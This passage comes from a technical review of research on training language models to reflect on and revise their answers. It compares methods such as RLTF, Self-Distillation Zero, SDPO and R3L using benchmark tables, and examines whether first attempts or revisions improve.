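| Task | First attempt, before | First attempt, after | With reflection and retry, before | With reflection and retry, after |
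|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 52.9 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| Countdown | 14.6 | 26.9 | 19.4 | 35.5 |

Most of the improvement came at the first attempt, before any reflection. On function calling, first attempts gained 7.8 points, while the points added by reflection rose only from about 3.5 to 4.7. On Countdown, first attempts gained 12.3 points, and the points added by reflection rose from 4.8 to 8.6. Qwen2.5-1.5B's first-attempt score on Countdown rose from 6.0% to 34.9%, while the other five models gained between 6.5 and 15.1 points.

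Bensal and colleagues trained ten models to reflect, and what the models learned was specific to the task. They also tested all ten on GSM8K, where better general reasoning should show. Eight scored slightly lower than before training, and the largest increase was half a point. These results don't support the researchers' suggestion that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general.

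The errors on Countdown suggest that some of what the model learned was the checker's full rule. The share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's equations that used the wrong numbers fell from 73.7% before training to 34.3% after. The checker required every given number to appear exactly once, but the prompt said only that each number could be used once, leaving it unclear whether all of them had to appear. A reflection that stated the full rule would often have led to a successful retry and earned a reward, and the rule would have been just as useful on the next first attempt. Some of the apparent skill at reflecting would then come from information missing from the first prompt, as it did with Self-Refine.

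Qwen2.5-1.5B learned more than how to follow the rule. Among its equations with valid numbers, the share that hit the target rose from about 29% to 54%. Qwen2.5-7B missed the target in 2.7% of cases, down from 25.4%, but used the wrong numbers in 55.6%, up from 39.1%.

The experiment has no single-turn control, so it can't show whether rewarding reflections improved first attempts more than rewarding the first attempts would have. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a reflection gives general advice or states the answer. If a model worked out the right equation in its reflection and copied it into the retry, training would reward that work, and the method would amount to practice at solving problems. In one published example, the reflection became shorter and more general after training, which suggests the model was giving advice, but this is only one example.

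### Predicting critiques during reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues added placement (d) to the two-attempt reinforcement learning described in the previous section. In their method, RLTF-FM, the model also learns to predict Qwen3-235B's critique from the question and its own first answer. The training objective is

two-attempt reward − λ × (−log π(c | x, y1)),

where λ sets how much the prediction counts. Plain two-attempt training is the same method with λ = 0, so the comparison isolates what learning to write the critiques adds to reading them. First-attempt accuracy was:

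| Test (training set) | Untrained | Two-attempt training | With critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 35.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 57.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Predicting the critiques improved scores on every test. Scores rose by more than 50 points on two of the puzzles, the largest gains in this area from a comparison that changes only one thing. The gain on Shortest Path also reflects that the model stopped answering "infeasible" to everything. Creative writing scores rose from 6.41 to 8.40 out of ten on one test, but only from 6.29 to 6.39 on the other.

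The paper's theoretical explanation starts from how little a model learns when it rarely succeeds. Suppose that a fraction ε of its answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer pushes the weights in some direction, and g is the size of the push along any one direction you choose to measure. After multiplication by the reward, every wrong answer contributes zero. The average push is then ε × E[g | right], and its root mean square is √(ε × E[g² | right]). Dividing the first by the second gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

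√ε × |E[g | right]| / √E[g² | right] ≤ √ε,

because an average can't be larger in size than the corresponding root mean square. The number of answers needed to tell even whether the push should be positive or negative grows as one over the square of this ratio, so it is at least of the order of 1/ε. For the untrained model on Binary Matrix, that is about 1,000 answers. On MATH500 it is about three.

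A second problem is that the right answers may all push the weights in the same few directions, with little effect in other useful directions. More answers would not fix this. Every answer can be critiqued, including the wrong ones, and different errors call for different critiques. Learning to predict these critiques can therefore push the weights in directions that the reward hardly does.

The proof of this second part assumes that the critiques vary enough to cover the neglected directions, which is much of what makes the claim plausible. It also applies only to a simplified model early in training, while its answers still resemble those of the untrained model. It shows only that the weights will move in the neglected directions. Song and colleagues state that they don't prove any improvement in reward, so the theory doesn't guarantee better answers.

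The results fit the theory fairly well, since the biggest gains came on puzzles that the untrained model almost never solved. They also fit a more ordinary explanation, that the smaller model is learning from a far more capable one. Qwen3-235B was told to analyse each solution step by step, so its critiques probably contain a good deal of correct reasoning. A model trained to write the critiques learns to produce that reasoning, while in plain two-attempt training it can only read it. A control trained to write Qwen3-235B's own solutions, like the one in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

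### Does revising improve as well?

The supervised critique data in *Critique Fine-Tuning* included no retries, so its models might have become better at solving problems without getting better at revising their answers. The researchers tested this in two ways with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one, the model solved a problem, criticised its solution and corrected it within a single reply. In the other, it criticised its solution separately and started again if it found a fault, up to eight times.

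Neither procedure helped much. The paper compares them with direct answers at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, but self-critique ran at higher temperatures, which lower accuracy by themselves. At equal temperatures, self-critique lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points on MATH, and its effect on Minerva-Math ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5. On a problem about counting the ways to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses, the model approved a solution that gave 1, and on another occasion rejected one that correctly gave 16.

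This looks like the second outcome set out at the start, with better first attempts and no useful revision. Training may still have improved the model's revising, though. The researchers didn't put the untrained model through the same procedures, and it may have been worse at revising.

In Bensal and colleagues' experiments, training improved both first attempts and retries. The raw gains from reflecting understate the improvement in retries, because the trained models had fewer failures left to fix. The share of failures that the retry fixed rose from about 7% to 12% on function calling and from 6% to 12% on Countdown. Some of those retries would probably have succeeded without any reflection. The models retried only after failing, so these figures don't show whether they would leave a correct answer unchanged.

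Song and colleagues let the models trained with RLTF-FM revise their answers for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, using the models' own critiques instead of Qwen3-235B's. Accuracy rose for the first few rounds and then levelled off. It rose most when training had also rewarded self-critiques that led to a correct second answer. Unlike the models in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, these models had practised revising as well as criticising, which may be why their critiques helped them more.

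Wang and colleagues tested revision on answers by a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had solved 7 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. They also tried a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o scored the quality of the checks in each reply and correct final answers earned a reward too. The results for the 7B reasoning model:

| Reviser | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after revision | Its own first attempts |
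|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 2 | 6 of 30 | 55.6% |
| Trained on its own critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 of 30 | 60.2% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 9 | 1 | 15 of 30 | 63.1% |

Revision improved much more than first attempts did, even allowing for the small number of problems. But the last column shows that the best reviser did better without the weaker model's answers. It got 63.1% of the problems right when it saw only the question, and 50% when it started from those answers.

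## How can a revision be turned into a better first answer?

In most of the experiments so far, training on revisions or critiques could change the first answer only through weights that the two tasks share. Placement (b) is more direct because it trains the model to produce the revised answer when given only the question.

### Fine-tuning on revisions

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried the simplest version, which they called imitation learning from language feedback, on summaries of Reddit posts. Paid annotators described the worst flaw in each summary. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 used that feedback to write five new summaries and picked the one that seemed to follow the feedback best. The researchers then fine-tuned the basic GPT-3 to write the chosen summary from the post alone.

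When the model was trained on 5,000 revisions, its summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. The rate was 27.3% after training on the 5,000 original summaries, the single-turn control, and 28.9% after training on human-written summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the four-point lead over the control is suggestive but not conclusive.

Feedback may not be the main reason for the lead. Judges preferred the revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time when the model revised without feedback, 63.9% with feedback, and 69.1% when it also chose the best of five. The control's summaries were not selected in this way.

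Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, used the method on MBPP exercises that the model CodeGen-Mono had failed in all 30 of its tries. People explained the bugs, and a copy of the model, fine-tuned on 44 human repairs, rewrote the programs. This produced working programs for 78 exercises. Training the original model on those programs raised its first-attempt accuracy on 100 other exercises from 26% to 36%. Training it on human-written repairs for the same 78 exercises raised accuracy to 33%, while training it on MBPP's reference solutions lowered accuracy to 22%. The researchers suggest that the reference solutions were harder to learn from because they were less like the programs the model would write itself.

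This experiment shows the clearest advantage of training on revisions. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct first attempts, can't use a question that the model always gets wrong. With feedback, the model may answer that question correctly in something close to its own style. The quality of the feedback matters, though. When InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote both the feedback and the revisions, first-attempt accuracy ended at 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt.

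Neither paper compared revisions with first attempts that had passed the same filter. In a side experiment, He and colleagues made that comparison on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.0% of the puzzles before training, 55.2% after fine-tuning on its own correct first attempts, and 63.0% after fine-tuning on a slightly smaller set of correct revisions. Fine-tuning on revisions without filtering them for correctness gave only 52.9%. So revising can produce better training text than answering once, but the same model reached about 91% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

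(Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses the same step to change a model's conduct, as a later section describes.)

### Reinforcing the revision as a first answer

Song and colleagues built this step into reinforcement learning. Their method, RLTF-SD, adds one update to the two-attempt training described earlier. For each question x:

1. The model writes a group of first attempts, and each earns a reward r1.
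2. Qwen3-235B writes a critique, c, of each attempt.
3. The model reads x, y1 and c, and writes a revision, y2, which earns r2.
4. Training changes π(y2 | x), the probability of giving that revision as a first answer, in proportion to

w = r2 − (mean of r1 over the group).

A positive w makes the revision more likely as an answer to the bare question, and a negative w makes it less likely.

Here, w is a revision's reward minus the mean reward of the first attempts. Suppose that two of eight first attempts are right and that all eight revisions are right. Every revision then gets w = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. GRPO would usually subtract the mean reward of the revisions themselves, which is 1, so every revision would get 1 − 1 = 0. The model would then learn nothing from the eight correct revisions, even though its first answers are still wrong three times out of four.

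Under the usual practice, a group of revisions provides no training signal when they all earn the same reward. If each of eight revisions is correct with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.95 it is about 66%, so very effective critiques would leave the model with little to learn from. Under Song and colleagues' rule, a correct revision still provides a training signal unless every first attempt is also correct.

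Another complication is that the model wrote y2 after seeing the critique, and might have been very unlikely to write it otherwise. The standard correction multiplies each update by π(y2 | x) / π(y2 | x, y1, c). This ratio is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so small differences build up. If each of 500 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. A few revisions with unusually large ratios would then dominate training. Song and colleagues left the ratio out, which biases the updates, but they found that training was more stable and scores were higher than when they included the ratio and limited its range. Training the model only to imitate correct revisions also did worse than leaving the ratio out.

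First-attempt results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent except for creative writing, which is out of ten:

| Test (training set) | Single-turn | Plain two-attempt | RLTF-SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
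| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Creative writing, LitBench | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 |
| Creative writing, WritingBench | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 |

Plain two-attempt training leaves a wide gap between first answers and answers written with a critique in view, and RLTF-SD closes much more of that gap on some tasks than on others. On Shortest Path, plain training reaches 83.6% at the second attempt, and RLTF-SD reaches 83.0% at the first. On Knights and Knaves, RLTF-SD's first attempts beat plain training's second attempts by 17 points. On MATH500, plain training with the DAPO questions scores 52.3% at the first attempt and 69.2% at the second, and RLTF-SD closes only 2.5 points of that 17-point gap.

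The likely reason is that Knights and Knaves puzzles have more in common with each other than competition problems do. The same procedure solves every Knights and Knaves puzzle, so a revision that follows it is a good model for answering the others. A revised answer to a competition problem mostly contains the solution to that one problem. Song and colleagues similarly note that gains were larger where the test resembled the training data.

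They also replaced the critique with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did clearly worse at both attempts, on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. So the content of the critique matters, though some of the improvement is probably again the larger model's knowledge. (RLTF-FM, which trains the model to predict the critiques, did better than RLTF-SD on the puzzles and MATH500, and worse on creative writing.)

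### Self-Distillation Zero

Self-Distillation Zero, a method from He and colleagues, does not use a stronger model. The only outside information it uses is whether the model's final answer was right. Its first phase is the combined training on placements (a) and (c) described earlier.

For the first phase, Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 10,000 questions once each and got about half of them right. After each wrong answer, the researchers inserted the fixed phrase "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." After each right one, they inserted a fixed sentence announcing that the model would rephrase the solution. The model then wrote three new versions of each answer. The researchers kept the versions that reached the correct answer and trained the model on 6,000 of the resulting examples, with these phrases in place of the critique. First attempts improved but became much longer.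 In a published example, the trained model backtracks partway through its answer in almost the same words as the training examples.

The second phase is meant to give the model the benefit of revising without the extra text. It uses 9,000 new questions and needs only one answer to each. Two copies of the phase-one model take part. One, the student, answers the question. The other, the reviser, stays frozen and reads the question, the student's whole answer and the phrase P, which tells it whether the answer was right. The reviser doesn't write a revision. Instead, the researchers feed it the student's answer again, token by token, as though it were the start of a revision, and record which token it would have put next at each point. The student learns to match those predictions by minimising

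Σ KL( π(· | x, y1 up to t) ‖ π_reviser(· | x, y1, P, y1 up to t) ),

where the sum runs over every position t in the answer, "y1 up to t" is the part of the answer before that position, and KL is the same measure of difference that SCoRe uses.

Take the earlier example, in which the model wrote "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 48, so the answer is 108." Suppose that after "7 × 6 =" the student gives 48 a probability of 0.6 and 42 a probability of 0.4. The reviser knows that the answer was wrong, and gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is

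0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75,

and the student can reduce it only by moving probability from 48 to 42. After "10 × 6 =" both copies expect 60, so the loss is near zero. It may also be small at the end, because both copies now have 48 in the text before them and 108 follows from it. An ordinary reward would have counted against every token in the answer alike, including the correct ones.

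Measurements on 200 answers are consistent with this. Most of the difference between student and reviser came from a small fraction of the tokens in wrong answers, but was spread more evenly in right ones. In one example that He and colleagues analysed closely, those tokens belonged to a faulty argument from symmetry. This is some evidence that the reviser locates errors, though the concentration alone doesn't prove it.

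Average first-attempt accuracy on the eight tests, for two models:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Self-distillation from worked solutions (SDFT) | 51.2 | 43.4 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Phase one | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

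Rejection fine-tuning, GRPO and SDFT each used 60,000 generated answers, while the two phases of Self-Distillation Zero used 49,000 in total. Doubling GRPO's samples raised its average on the six mathematics tests only slightly, from 51.7% to 52.3%, compared with 57.3% for Self-Distillation Zero. However, GRPO did better than Self-Distillation Zero for both models on held-out questions from the mathematics training set (62.9% against 60.4% for Qwen).

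The second phase added only 2.7 points for Qwen, and about 80% of that came from two programming tests and HMMT, a mathematics competition. It had a more striking effect on length. First attempts on AIME 2024, which had more than doubled in length during phase one, shrank to an average of 3,518 tokens, slightly fewer than before any training. Their accuracy still rose from 66.7% to 68.3%. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me start over" also became less common during the second phase, so extra revising inside the reply probably doesn't explain the gain that remains.

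The model also stayed better at revising than it was before training, so both its first answers and its revisions improved. When the researchers told it whether its first answer was right, its revisions raised accuracy on AIME from 68.3% to 73.6%. That net gain equals 16.7% of the first answers that were wrong, compared with 15.0% after phase one and 2.7% before training.

He and colleagues conclude that the model has to practise revising before the second phase can work. When they ran that phase on the untrained model, average accuracy rose only from 49.8% to 51.4%, and the model got no better at revising. But the second phase adds only 2.7 points even when it follows the first, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Most of the total gain comes from the first phase. The second seems mainly to preserve that gain while removing the extra text, which makes answers faster and cheaper.

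The process may be repeatable. When progress stalled, the researchers replaced the frozen reviser with the newly trained model and continued. Accuracy on the held-out mathematics questions rose by at least three more points.

### Using feedback without writing a revision

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use a similar loss in their method, SDPO, but skip the practice at revising. After the model answers, a second copy reads the question together with feedback, such as an error message from a program that crashed. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, it reads that solution as well. This copy, the self-teacher, then assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the original answer. Training pushes each possible token up or down by

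log [ π(token | x, feedback, answer so far) / π(token | x, answer so far) ].

With the invented probabilities from the multiplication example, 48 would get log(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.8 and 42 would get log(0.9/0.4) ≈ +0.8.

The main test was 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on successful new answers written by the self-teacher, as in the 2023 experiments, it solved 42.7%. Training on finished revisions therefore captured little of SDPO's advantage over GRPO, most of which came from matching the teacher on the student's own text. SDPO also scored 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start, so its advantage didn't depend on the teacher improving.

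For these figures, the model appears to have practised on the same 131 problems it was tested on, with half of the checks on each program held back for the final test. The figures therefore measure how much feedback on a problem improves later first attempts at that problem, which is easier than improving first attempts at new ones. On science questions and tool use, where the researchers kept training and test questions separate, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

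SDPO works better when the model can already use feedback well. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with size, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. When the self-teacher changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged.

More surprisingly, adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered the trained model's score from 48.3% to 44.5%. Both prompts included error messages and a correct solution. Before training, the self-teacher's new answers produced the same result as the failed attempt 30.0% of the time when the prompt included that attempt, and 10.1% when it didn't. The trained model's word choice also became less varied, which Hübotter and colleagues interpret as a loss of exploration, since a model that keeps writing similar answers is less likely to find a better one.

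Self-Distillation Zero also shows the failed attempt to its reviser, yet it works. This may be because its first phase trains the reviser to start again after a wrong answer. That would also help explain why the second phase did so little for a model without this training.

### Revising only from the point of failure

A model can get many steps of a long task right before making a mistake, and a complete rewrite discards those good steps. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model diagnose its attempt, identify the step where it went wrong, and retry from there with the diagnosis in view. The training text joins the original opening to the new ending and leaves out the diagnosis. Updates apply only from the point where the two attempts differ. The eight attempts at each question include four retries, so the method uses no more attempts than GRPO.

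The method has other parts too. It triples the influence of successful attempts, and it keeps training the model on diagnoses and guided retries that worked. The researchers removed the reflecting and retrying to see what it contributed. Scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (simulated online shopping) and two mathematics tests:

| Test | GRPO | R3L without reflection | R3L |
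|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 72.0 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| WebShop | 61.4 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K | 47.4 | 56.2 | 72.1 |
| MATH500 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 42.4 |

Reflecting and retrying accounts for less than half of R3L's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld, but more than 60% of it on the other three tests. The mathematics scores are suspiciously low, however. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, what appears to be the same model scored 53.2% on MATH500 without any training. Shi and colleagues required an unfamiliar answer format, which they say can lower scores, so the retries may have partly taught the model the format. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, R3L's lead over GRPO was 3.5 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on GSM8K.

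### When the revision relies on what the first answer lacks

All these methods train a model to answer without information that helped produce the training signal. In the simplest failure, a revision begins "You're right, 7 × 6 is 42," and the model learns to write this when given only the question, as if the user had corrected it. Checking the final answer wouldn't remove such examples, because the answer is right.

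A subtler version does much more damage. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 difficult mathematics problems. Without a solution to consult, the model got 30% right, and its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times. When given a full solution, it got 98% right, averaging 1,873 tokens and about nine such words. It no longer had to search for the answer or test its guesses.

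The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other, always with the question alone as input:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers written alone | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers written with a solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

Although every training answer was correct, training on those written with help cut accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than half. The model had learned to write as if it already knew the solution. SDPO also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, by about 40%, when its self-teacher was given full solutions, while GRPO raised it slightly. The loss was smaller when the self-teacher was given only the final write-up, without the reasoning that led to it.

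This seems to contradict Hübotter and colleagues, who found that SDPO made answers more than three times shorter and also more accurate. In one of their examples, the GRPO model's output included "Wait" 25 times and a remark that it was going in circles. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the questions are. A model can learn to answer a narrow range of chemistry questions confidently and directly, but mathematics tests contain unfamiliar problems, on which it still needs to question its first idea. This explanation makes both results seem believable, and it implies that a method for improving first answers should be tested on questions unlike those used in training.

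In theory, a student can learn nothing from a teacher that would always succeed itself. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a small example. An answer is a string of T zeros and ones, and it is correct only if all its digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random, so for T = 10 it succeeds on average once in 512 tries. The teacher reads the student's complete answer and recommends its last digit at every position. If the teacher followed its own advice, it would always succeed. But the student has to choose each digit before the last one exists. At that point the teacher's advice is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so on average it matches what the student already does, and training changes nothing. The example is artificial, but the reviser in Self-Distillation Zero also reads the whole answer before judging its beginning, so the student could be unable to follow some of its advice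 for the same reason.

Much of the newer work therefore concerns what the teacher should see. A review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), concludes that information becomes riskier the more it presupposes the solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) compares three kinds of help that omit the solution's explicit steps. It also notes earlier findings that teachers who see a full solution become poorly calibrated in their confidence and biased towards that solution. The answers on which the student trains also matter. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) kept the teacher's information fixed and changed those answers, which could reverse the effect in both model families tested.

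By this standard, being told only whether an answer was right or wrong is fairly safe, which may be part of why Self-Distillation Zero could shorten answers without losing accuracy. But He and colleagues tested it on models that give fairly short, direct answers, whereas many current models reason at length before they respond. In a preliminary experiment, they applied SDFT, whose teacher sees a worked solution, to Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning on during training. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.7% on AIME 2024 and from 64.7% to 53.9% on AIME 2025. With extended reasoning off during training but on for the test, the scores were 73.3% and 61.6%. He and colleagues suggest that long reasoning contains false starts that are useful to the search, and that a teacher judging one token at a time can't easily tell them from mistakes.

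## Which answer improves in models that revise while they reason?

Reasoning models make it harder to tell which answer training has improved, because they may reach an answer, check it and replace it in their reasoning before they respond. The first reply a user sees can therefore already be a revision, as sometimes happened after the first phase of Self-Distillation Zero.

Take 17 × 6 again. If a model works out 108 in its reasoning, notices the slip and responds with 102, the first attempt is right, but the first candidate answer, meaning the first one the model reached inside its reasoning, was wrong. The identity for two attempts now applies within a single reply:

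first-attempt accuracy = first-candidate accuracy + corrected share − spoiled share,

where the last two terms count changes between the first candidate and the response. Training on chains that contain revisions could improve the first candidate, the later changes, or both.

### How much comes after the first candidate

To separate first answers from revisions, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 replies from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. Another language model, the extractor, read the reasoning in each reply and marked candidate answers, which were lines that answered the question or left only a trivial step, such as taking a remainder. The paper uses "reflection" for the text after the first candidate. People checked 426 of the marked candidates and judged 94% of them correctly marked. They saw only marked candidates, so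 the check could not reveal any that the extractor had missed. However, three other versions of the extractor placed the first candidate at similar points.

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning the next candidate repeated the last answer, whether right or wrong. Corrections usually made up less than 2%. Averaged over the five tests, everything after the first candidate added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy and used 17% to 48% of the tokens.

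Those figures make correction look rarer than it was. A chain can confirm the same right answer five times, and each confirmation counts as a reflection. Most first candidates were also right, which left little to correct. Accuracy for two of the models shows how much the benefit varied:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, first candidate | Qwen3-8B, response | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first candidate | DeepSeek-R1-0528, response |
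|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 95.2 | 98.4 |

Reflection removed two-thirds of both models' errors on MATH500 but almost none on AIME 2024. Some of the MATH500 gain may be measurement error, because if the extractor records an intermediate value as an answer, the model appears to correct a wrong first answer. About 6% of extractions were faulty, which could account for a good part of the three-to-five-point gain.

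Stopping the reasoning early tests the effect of reflection more directly. When a small trained detector stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. This 3.8-point loss is close to the extractor-based estimate of 3.5 points for reflection, so the text after the first candidate seems to add about that much accuracy on these tests.

Models don't do the most checking where it might help most. Qwen3-8B produced an average of 6.9 candidate answers per chain on MATH500 and only 3.7 on AIME 2025, which is much harder. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for checks that change nothing. They had three reasoning models guess answers without reasoning, 64 times per question. When the guesses were far from the answer the model later reached by reasoning, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer. The researchers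 then deleted the question from the context of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as soon as it reached an answer. The remaining reasoning shrank by 31% to 53%, with little effect on accuracy. Much of the checking may therefore start because the answer conflicts with what the model would have guessed without reasoning, rather than because the model has found a flaw in its work.

### What models learn from chains with more reflection

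Kang and colleagues tested whether training on reflection is useful if most of it changes nothing. They used reasoning chains by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and had stated it more than six times. They made six datasets from each source by cutting the chains after each of the first six candidate answers, then having the original model write its response from there. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest chains covered 6,754 questions and the one with the longest covered 3,405. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset.

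Models trained on the longest chains did better than those trained on the shortest. The gains in points, averaged over the two models:

| Source of the chains | Total gain | From the first candidate | From later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

The shortest chains serve as a control because they contain ordinary solutions to twice as many questions for the same amount of training text. Training on text written after an answer therefore improved first candidates more than training on additional questions did. The margin is also larger than An and colleagues' gain from explained corrections. But later reflection contributed 30% of the gain with DeepSeek-R1's chains and 7% with Qwen3-8B's, so the finding that nearly all the benefit goes to the first candidate depends partly on which model produced the training chains.

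The training data makes it less surprising that these models learned little about correction. Even the dataset cut at the first candidate answer contained only right answers, so the extra text in the other datasets must mostly have been review of answers that were already right.

Kang and colleagues suggest that reflection helps because it shows the model several ways of solving each problem. They did not measure how varied the methods in the chains were, or compare the chains with several separate solutions to each question at the same total length. Practice at checking is another possible cause. Learning to judge solutions probably helped Chen and colleagues' models solve problems, and a chain with five checks of its answer gives the model a lot of practice at judging.

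Reinforcement learning also improved first answers more than revisions. Kang and colleagues compared two open models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. First-candidate accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the smaller model and 4.6 for the larger, while the gain from later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. This happened even though a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model reaches it at once or by correcting itself. These results don't show that revising caused the improvement, because neither comparison includes a model trained on the same problems without reflecting.

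### More corrections in the data, but no more corrections

A dataset that mostly confirms right answers is unlikely to teach a model to fix wrong ones, so Kang and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems. For each problem, they had two reasoning chains by Qwen3-8B, one with at least one correction and one that only confirmed a right answer. They built five datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems came with the chain containing a correction.

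The share of training chains that contained a correction made no consistent difference. Llama's accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3%, and Qwen's between 43.1% and 44.8%, with no trend in either. The chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed low, at 5.0% to 5.9% for Llama and 3.6% to 4.6% for Qwen. For Qwen, this chance was lowest when every training chain contained a correction.

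This result is evidence against the idea that models learn to correct errors by copying chains that contain corrections, although the test may be weak. A single correction can be a few lines in a chain of thousands of tokens, so corrections may have made up little of the text even in the 100% dataset. Every chain in that dataset also contained a wrong candidate, and training on it did not lower final accuracy. Learning to write errors that are later corrected seems to have done little harm here, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments with inserted mistakes.

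*Self-Correction Bench* seems at first to contradict this null result. Ken Tsui, who created it, put the same error in one of two places: in the user's message, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. He defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot is zero if a model recovers equally well from errors in its own reply and in the user's message, and 100% if it never recovers from an error in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without extended reasoning. These models could often fix a user's error, but went along with the same error when it appeared to be their own. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they recovered better from errors in their own replies than from the user's.

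Tsui traces the difference to training data. In the ordinary datasets used to teach models to follow instructions, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of reasoning chains, the medians were 30 and 170. When he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of these, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The improvement appeared on arithmetic and mathematics problems even though over 98% of the examples were not mathematical, so the model had probably learned a general habit of checking its own text.

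The two results are consistent if training on chains teaches a model to start checking without making it much better at finding the right answer. All five of Kang and colleagues' datasets contained plenty of checking, so every model could learn to do it, and changing the number of successful corrections did not add to what they learned about checking.

Tsui's planted errors were also easier than a model's own. Many were slips that the model already had the knowledge to fix, such as an answer that was off by one. When he took errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Training a model to question itself can't recover many errors of that kind if it doesn't recognise them even in someone else's work. (The share could be somewhat higher in practice, since failing to catch an error once doesn't prove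 that a model lacks the knowledge.)

### Repairs made before the first candidate

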